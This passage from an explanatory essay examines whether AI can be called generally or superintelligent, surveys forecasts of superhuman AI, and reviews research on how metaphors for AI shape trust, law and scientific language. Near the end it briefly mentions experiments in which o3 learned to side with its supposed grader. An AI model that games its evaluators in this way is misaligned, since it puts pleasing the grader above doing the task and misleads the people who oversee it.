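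Kelly concludes that machines will be different from people rather than superior to them, and that no single system will do everything better. He also argues from engineering that nobody can optimize a design for every purpose at once, so specialized minds will outperform a general-purpose one.

The prediction that no single system will do everything better has held up so far. The engineer's argument has held up less well, since Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general assistant rather than a specialized theorem prover. Kelly also goes too far in calling the comparison meaningless. Physical strength has many dimensions too, such as lifting, gripping and pulling, but a gorilla is stronger than a person because it is better at practically all of them.

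Comparisons become arbitrary only when each side is better at something, because the result then depends on how much each subject counts, and the scores don't determine that. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 54 on pictures, while a person scores 20 and 93. If both subjects count equally, the model averages 74.5 and the person 56.5. If pictures count three times as much as mathematics, the person averages 74.75 and the model 64.25.

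Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this argument in general form. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the more goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. There are a huge number of goals and environments and no correct way to list or weigh them, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices.

This is a strong objection to graphs that show AI climbing past the level of a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein. It is also a problem for Altman and Brockman, whose limits need an agreed measure of how far AI exceeds people. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to outperform people in nearly every domain and so doesn't need to add the domains together. But people would still have to decide what counts as a domain. "Virtually all" would mean something different if everyday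 vision were one small domain among hundreds than if it were hundreds of domains.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell focuses on what this unevenness means for testing. Her essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, uses a newer term for how models do very well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

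Among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, so an exam on a few tasks can indicate skill at the rest. Mitchell argues that this reasoning fails for models, which may have read the exam questions or may get right answers for the wrong reasons. A network that was good at spotting skin cancer had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors often photographed malignant growths next to a ruler. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since their subjects can't explain how they reached an answer.

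The kiwi problem is old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably get it right. Epoch's results support her view better. Two models with similar benchmark scores were 17 points apart on real work, which is the sort of gap she warns about.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that a system that works very differently from a human brain should fail in different places, even if it is extremely capable. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a mind that doesn't, but this doesn't show that people lack general intelligence. A system can likewise make a strange error and still have great general ability. For the same reason, an excellent result on an IQ test or in mathematics doesn't prove that a system is good at anything else.

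A model that misreads one flag may still be remarkably intelligent. But hundreds of failures of the same kind are evidence about a whole domain, and Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance across domains. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on Elorian's 522 questions, so it may still have great general intelligence, but it is not superintelligent in the strict sense.

### Ahead where it matters

People who expect superintelligence can accept all of this and still argue that a system doesn't need to be good at everything to outperform people where it matters. Bostrom listed six kinds of task that would give a machine power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and earning money. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that a machine be better than people at designing machines.

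Chilson and Schwitzgebel add a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that supports this reply. Many people imagine that AI will become about as capable as a person in every way before it goes further. If they wait for that stage as a warning sign, they may be caught off guard, because a system could be superhuman in dangerous ways without ever resembling a person.

Models have also improved in areas where they were weak. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of reasoning with visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to at least 74.2%, though the model with the later score used tools. The best models had little difficulty on a single try even with *Humanity's First Exam*, which started from questions that some model had failed.

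This is a good reply, but it has two problems. Developers work hardest on the tests that everyone watches, so progress on those tests probably overstates how fast AI's weak skills are improving in general. A weak skill also matters a great deal when a task can't be finished without it. Suppose AI does 90% of a research project 100 times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The whole project goes only about nine times as fast. If Epoch's models can't tell which findings are important, someone has to do that part.

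The same arithmetic gives some support to the reply. If AI learns to do 99% of the project, the speed-up rises from nine times to about fifty times. Closing the last few gaps could therefore speed up the project far more than closing the earlier ones did, and an uneven system might look unimpressive until shortly before it became overwhelming.

### When forecasters expect the threshold

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all contributors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman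 AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

In a debate Patel hosted in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records.

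| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 |
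| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | median 2050 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The institute's milestone requires less skill than the AI Futures Project's, since a 90th-percentile professional is well below a top expert. But it requires that skill in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single persistent weakness could delay it for years. A system with uneven abilities could replace the best AI researchers long before it reached that level in every such occupation. The institute also asked people to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, and it polled them in April and May, before the year's largest advances in mathematics.

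The disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project is harder to explain away, because their milestones are similar and Erdil gives a lower probability despite a deadline one year later. The project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Whether that speed-up continues depends partly on how soon models learn to recognize an important result. None of the six models Epoch tested could do this to an employee's standard.

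## How a metaphor changes what people expect and do

When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", he assumed a new name would change how people think about it. Psychologists have tested this kind of assumption, first with crime and later with AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime.

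The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern. According to The Stanford Daily, 71% of people in one of the experiments proposed more law enforcement after reading about a beast, compared with 54% after reading about a virus. The metaphor therefore changed the answer of about one reader in six, and most people favoured enforcement either way. Only 15 of the 485 students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most chose the statistics, which can't explain the difference.

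The effect remained when the report used the word "beast" or "virus" only once, in its first sentence. It disappeared when people thought of a synonym for one of these words and then read a report that contained neither, so having animals or diseases in mind was not enough to produce it. A metaphor in the report's last sentence also had no effect in a version of the experiment where people chose what to investigate next. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how readers interpret what comes after it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported an effect even on people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

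Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that other phrases in the report were contributing to the metaphor's effect, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which suits both an animal attack and a disease. They wrote a version without such phrases and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". In four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, they found no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime made people more favorable to enforcement whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers gave the fourth enough participants to detect one.

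Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found the effect again in both new data and another laboratory's data. They also found that the meaning of one of the answer options had changed by 2014. Such a change can matter a lot, because researchers have to count every answer as either enforcement or reform. The 2013 study, for instance, counted neighbourhood watches and community outreach as enforcement, though a participant might well choose them as the gentler option.

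Most of these results fit a small effect that depends on the details of the text and the answers, so a new word for AI won't necessarily shift public opinion by 17 percentage points. But people may be easier to influence about a technology that is new to them than about crime, since most already have opinions about crime.

### The same assistant with different introductions

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested this with a travel assistant in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). Participants planned a holiday by messaging what they thought was an AI system, but customer-support workers typed the replies, using a fixed database of flights and hotels. The workers didn't know how the researchers had introduced the assistant to each participant.

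Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, which suggests low competence. Others read that it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and a fifth group got no description. The bot described as a professional should get the best ratings if people mostly see what they expect, but the one described as a toddler should get them if people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations.

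| Average rating out of 5 | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the assistant | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who only read the description | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 140 people, and the last from another with 80. People who expected little liked the assistant better after using it, but few people wanted to try one described as a toddler. A further experiment with 120 people added descriptions in between, such as a middle schooler and a recent graduate. Only the toddler description gained much from low expectations, so a slightly modest description may achieve very little.

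Participants were more willing to cooperate with an assistant when its description suggested warmth, and their conversations with it were longer, averaging 101 words instead of 82. The kinds of words people used did not differ measurably between the groups, so the ratings seem to reflect what participants expected more than what happened in the conversations.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a designer could attract people with a competent image and then have the assistant admit early on that it is still learning. But the workers behind the assistant were competent, so a modest description could only lead to a pleasant surprise. An assistant that performed like a toddler might not benefit from being described as one. The experiment measured how much people liked the assistant after a short task, but not whether they checked what it told them, which matters more when a description overstates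 the assistant's ability.

### What Americans compare AI to

The researchers supplied the descriptions in that experiment, whereas Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). About 5% chose a library or encyclopedia, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief. So the public already had all the main ideas that experts argue about. Over the period, people compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers, search engines and mirrors.

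Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer automatically. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to compare how likely the sentence was with "he" or "she" and with "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". On the automatic scores, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

The scores are rough. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things well, and the program that measured warmth gave a positive score to "It grinds my gears". The shift from computers to teachers and friends is easier to trust, because it depends only on sorting the answers. People may also have been responding reasonably to the products, which were becoming more conversational.

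People's metaphors were related to their trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But the survey can't show whether the metaphor or the level of trust came first, since someone may choose the word "thief" because they already distrust AI companies. Human-like metaphors also don't always go with higher trust, as women and non-binary people used more of them than men did but trusted AI less.

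The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. That study was correlational too, but it suggests that calling a chatbot "brilliant" may lead to more overreliance than calling it "caring".

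### Analogies in court

Judges often have to apply old rules to new things, so they can hardly avoid analogies. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, surveys 55 descriptions of AI, from "brain" and "black box" to "weapon" and "the new electricity". Maas argues that such descriptions influence which technologies people build, which effects researchers study and which laws seem relevant. For example, if legislators think of AI as a product, product-safety law seems to fit, but it may not cover dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system.

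Maas's history doesn't always separate the influence of a metaphor from the politics behind it. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as aids to human thinking and paid less attention to building machines that think. But the campaign was anti-American from the start and also attacked genetics, so campaigners might have attacked cybernetics whatever metaphor it used.

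His copyright example is clearer. People suing the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store the training pictures as compressed copies. Critics of that description instead compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A collage contains pieces of other people's pictures, but an inspector's notes may not infringe anyone's rights.

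The metaphor "collage tool" can be wrong, because it includes a factual claim about what the program stores. The tests on books showed that such a claim can be true of one work and false of another. Maas says that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but that is too generous here.

The words people use for an AI system can also affect who gets blamed for harm. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling an AI system an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

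According to Freire and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell warned in a 2024 *Science* article that phrases such as "AI thinks" and "alien intelligence" can mislead scientists as well as the public, particularly about how general a system's abilities are. She would rather say that a system's output contains the answer than that the system knows it. A regulator who hears that a system "understands" medicine might see less need for further tests.

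### The case of "hallucination"

People often say that a language model "hallucinates" when it generates a false statement that sounds confident. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers cited nonexistent court decisions that a chatbot had generated.

The word "hallucination" fits in several ways. An invented court decision can be as detailed as a real one, it corresponds to nothing in the world, and the system need not be trying to deceive anyone. But a person who hallucinates seems to see or hear something, and a chatbot that writes a false citation has no such experience. The word also suggests a system that normally perceives reality and has temporarily stopped doing so, but a model can produce true and false citations by the same process of choosing likely tokens. Someone who thinks of the false ones as rare episodes may trust the others too much.

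Freire and colleagues discuss three proposed replacements, and each suggests a different remedy:

- "Confabulation" is a psychologist's word for filling a gap in memory with a plausible story. It suggests giving the model the missing information, for instance by letting it search. This fits the finding that models make more mistakes about facts that are rare in their training text.
- "Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk produced without concern for whether it is true. It suggests changing what training rewards. This fits the finding that most tests reward a model for guessing, but it fits less well when training already rewards correct answers.
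- "Mirage" emphasizes the appearance of understanding that a user sees. It suggests teaching users to be careful. But an invented court decision is false whether or not anyone is taken in by it.

No single word covers both missing information and a reward for guessing, but a court doesn't need one, because a judge can require lawyers to confirm that every decision they cite exists. Lin points out that after *Mata*, some courts made rules about "AI use" in general instead of addressing invented sources.

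### Modest words can mislead too

One might think that the safest policy is always to choose the least impressive description. Lin argues that this leads to mistakes as well, and lists six misconceptions that each start from something true:

| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining rewards predicting the next token | Later training and tools change what a system can do |
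| Models give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | Prompts and settings strongly affect how bland the output is |
| Models just memorize their training data | They do reproduce some passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything users say, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store information elsewhere and reuse it |
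| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products also have separate filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs or feelings |

Lin's examples show how both kinds of language can lead to wrong predictions. A language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genetics test, compared with at most 0.44 for models without such tools. People who thought of it as "just autocomplete" would have had little reason to expect that. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. People who thought of it as a brilliant colleague might have expected it to help doctors a lot, but doctors with access to it scored only two points higher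 than those without, a difference that could have been chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

Scientific publishers have written some of the modest descriptions of AI into their rules. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creativity as something a system either has or lacks, when an editor needs to know how reliable the system is at a particular task. The statement is also hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. Still, it may have done little damage. In an analysis Lin cites, about 70% of journals had AI policies, but AI-assisted writing kept increasing and was no less common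 in those journals than in the others.

Freire and colleagues worry more about human-like language, but they also mention the objection that comparing a model to a library hides its ability to transform information and produce new combinations. Some of their advice goes too far. They recommend that researchers avoid writing "ChatGPT performs at a human level on this benchmark" and instead write that they observe its outputs reaching a score similar to people's. The longer sentence adds no information about ChatGPT, and few readers of the shorter one would conclude that ChatGPT has a mind.

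Lin gives examples instead of measurements, so it is unclear whether modest or human-like language causes more mistakes. Lin's alternative, that language models are "simulators of discourse and task performance", is also a metaphor, close to the one janus proposed in 2022.

### Seeing people as language models

People have long described their own minds in terms of the latest machines, including hydraulic systems, clockwork and computers. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that language models may be next, and defines the term as the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. Altman's tweet calling himself and his readers stochastic parrots is a joking version of this belief.

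Capraro proposes two ways the belief that humans think like language models could spread. First, people notice that models write like humans and may infer that humans think like models. Second, as terms such as "prompt", "training data" and "next-token prediction" become familiar, people start using them to describe themselves. Claude's way of adding numbers shows that similar output is not reliable evidence of similar thinking.

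He then describes the harm this could do. A manager who sees employees as producers of text might think they are easier to replace. A doctor might pay too much attention to what patients say and miss that a patient who speaks fluently looks much worse than last week. And if people see their actions as output generated from earlier input, they may find it harder to hold each other responsible.

All of this is a hypothesis. Capraro states that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may prove negligible. He also leaves open whether people who use language models a lot are more prone to the belief or are protected by their technical knowledge. He proposes developing a questionnaire and running experiments in which people are exposed to language models and then asked how they think the mind works.

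The questionnaire will be hard to write because the definition covers only *biased* belief. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so a psychologist with good evidence for one of these similarities could give the same answer as someone influenced by a week of talking to a chatbot.

### Whether people can do without metaphors

The computer scientist Boaz Barak distrusts every popular metaphor for AI. In his 2023 Windows on Theory blog post, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, he argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing and that nobody understands it well enough to predict its future from a comparison.

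Barak's best example compares two versions of GPT-3. The larger one was only a slightly better "parrot", giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7% instead of 14%. But it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. Someone who thought of the models only as parrots would not have expected such a large difference. Barak also argues that the "blurry JPEG" comparison makes it hard to see why ChatGPT already had 100 million users when they could still read the original web. He jokes that the shoggoth is a perfect metaphor because no one knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree with it.

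Rejecting a metaphor sometimes helped Barak make a better prediction. People who imagine AI as a new species with a bigger brain may expect it to overtake humans at everything at once. Barak expected a long period in which AI and people would have different strengths, which describes the models of late 2026 well. He was less successful in rejecting the metaphor of a genie, who grants a wish literally and ruins it. He thought this problem and its solutions were well understood. But later experiments on o3, in which training made the model side more with its supposed grader, suggest that the genie was a useful warning.

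Defenders of metaphors usually reply that people can't reason about a new thing without comparing it to something familiar. Maas doubts that policy debates could avoid analogies even if everyone wanted them to, and notes that even a precise legal definition can influence how people see a technology. Barak largely agrees. He uses metaphors in teaching and research, and has one of his own, the "intelligence forklift". He objects to saying "AI is like X", but would accept "this aspect of AI is like X", because readers then know what to check.

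Barak's example of a metaphor that worked is Turing's 1936 design for a general computing machine. At that time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing began by imagining one writing symbols on squared paper. He then specified each step so exactly that a machine could carry it out, so his argument no longer depended on how much a machine resembled a person.
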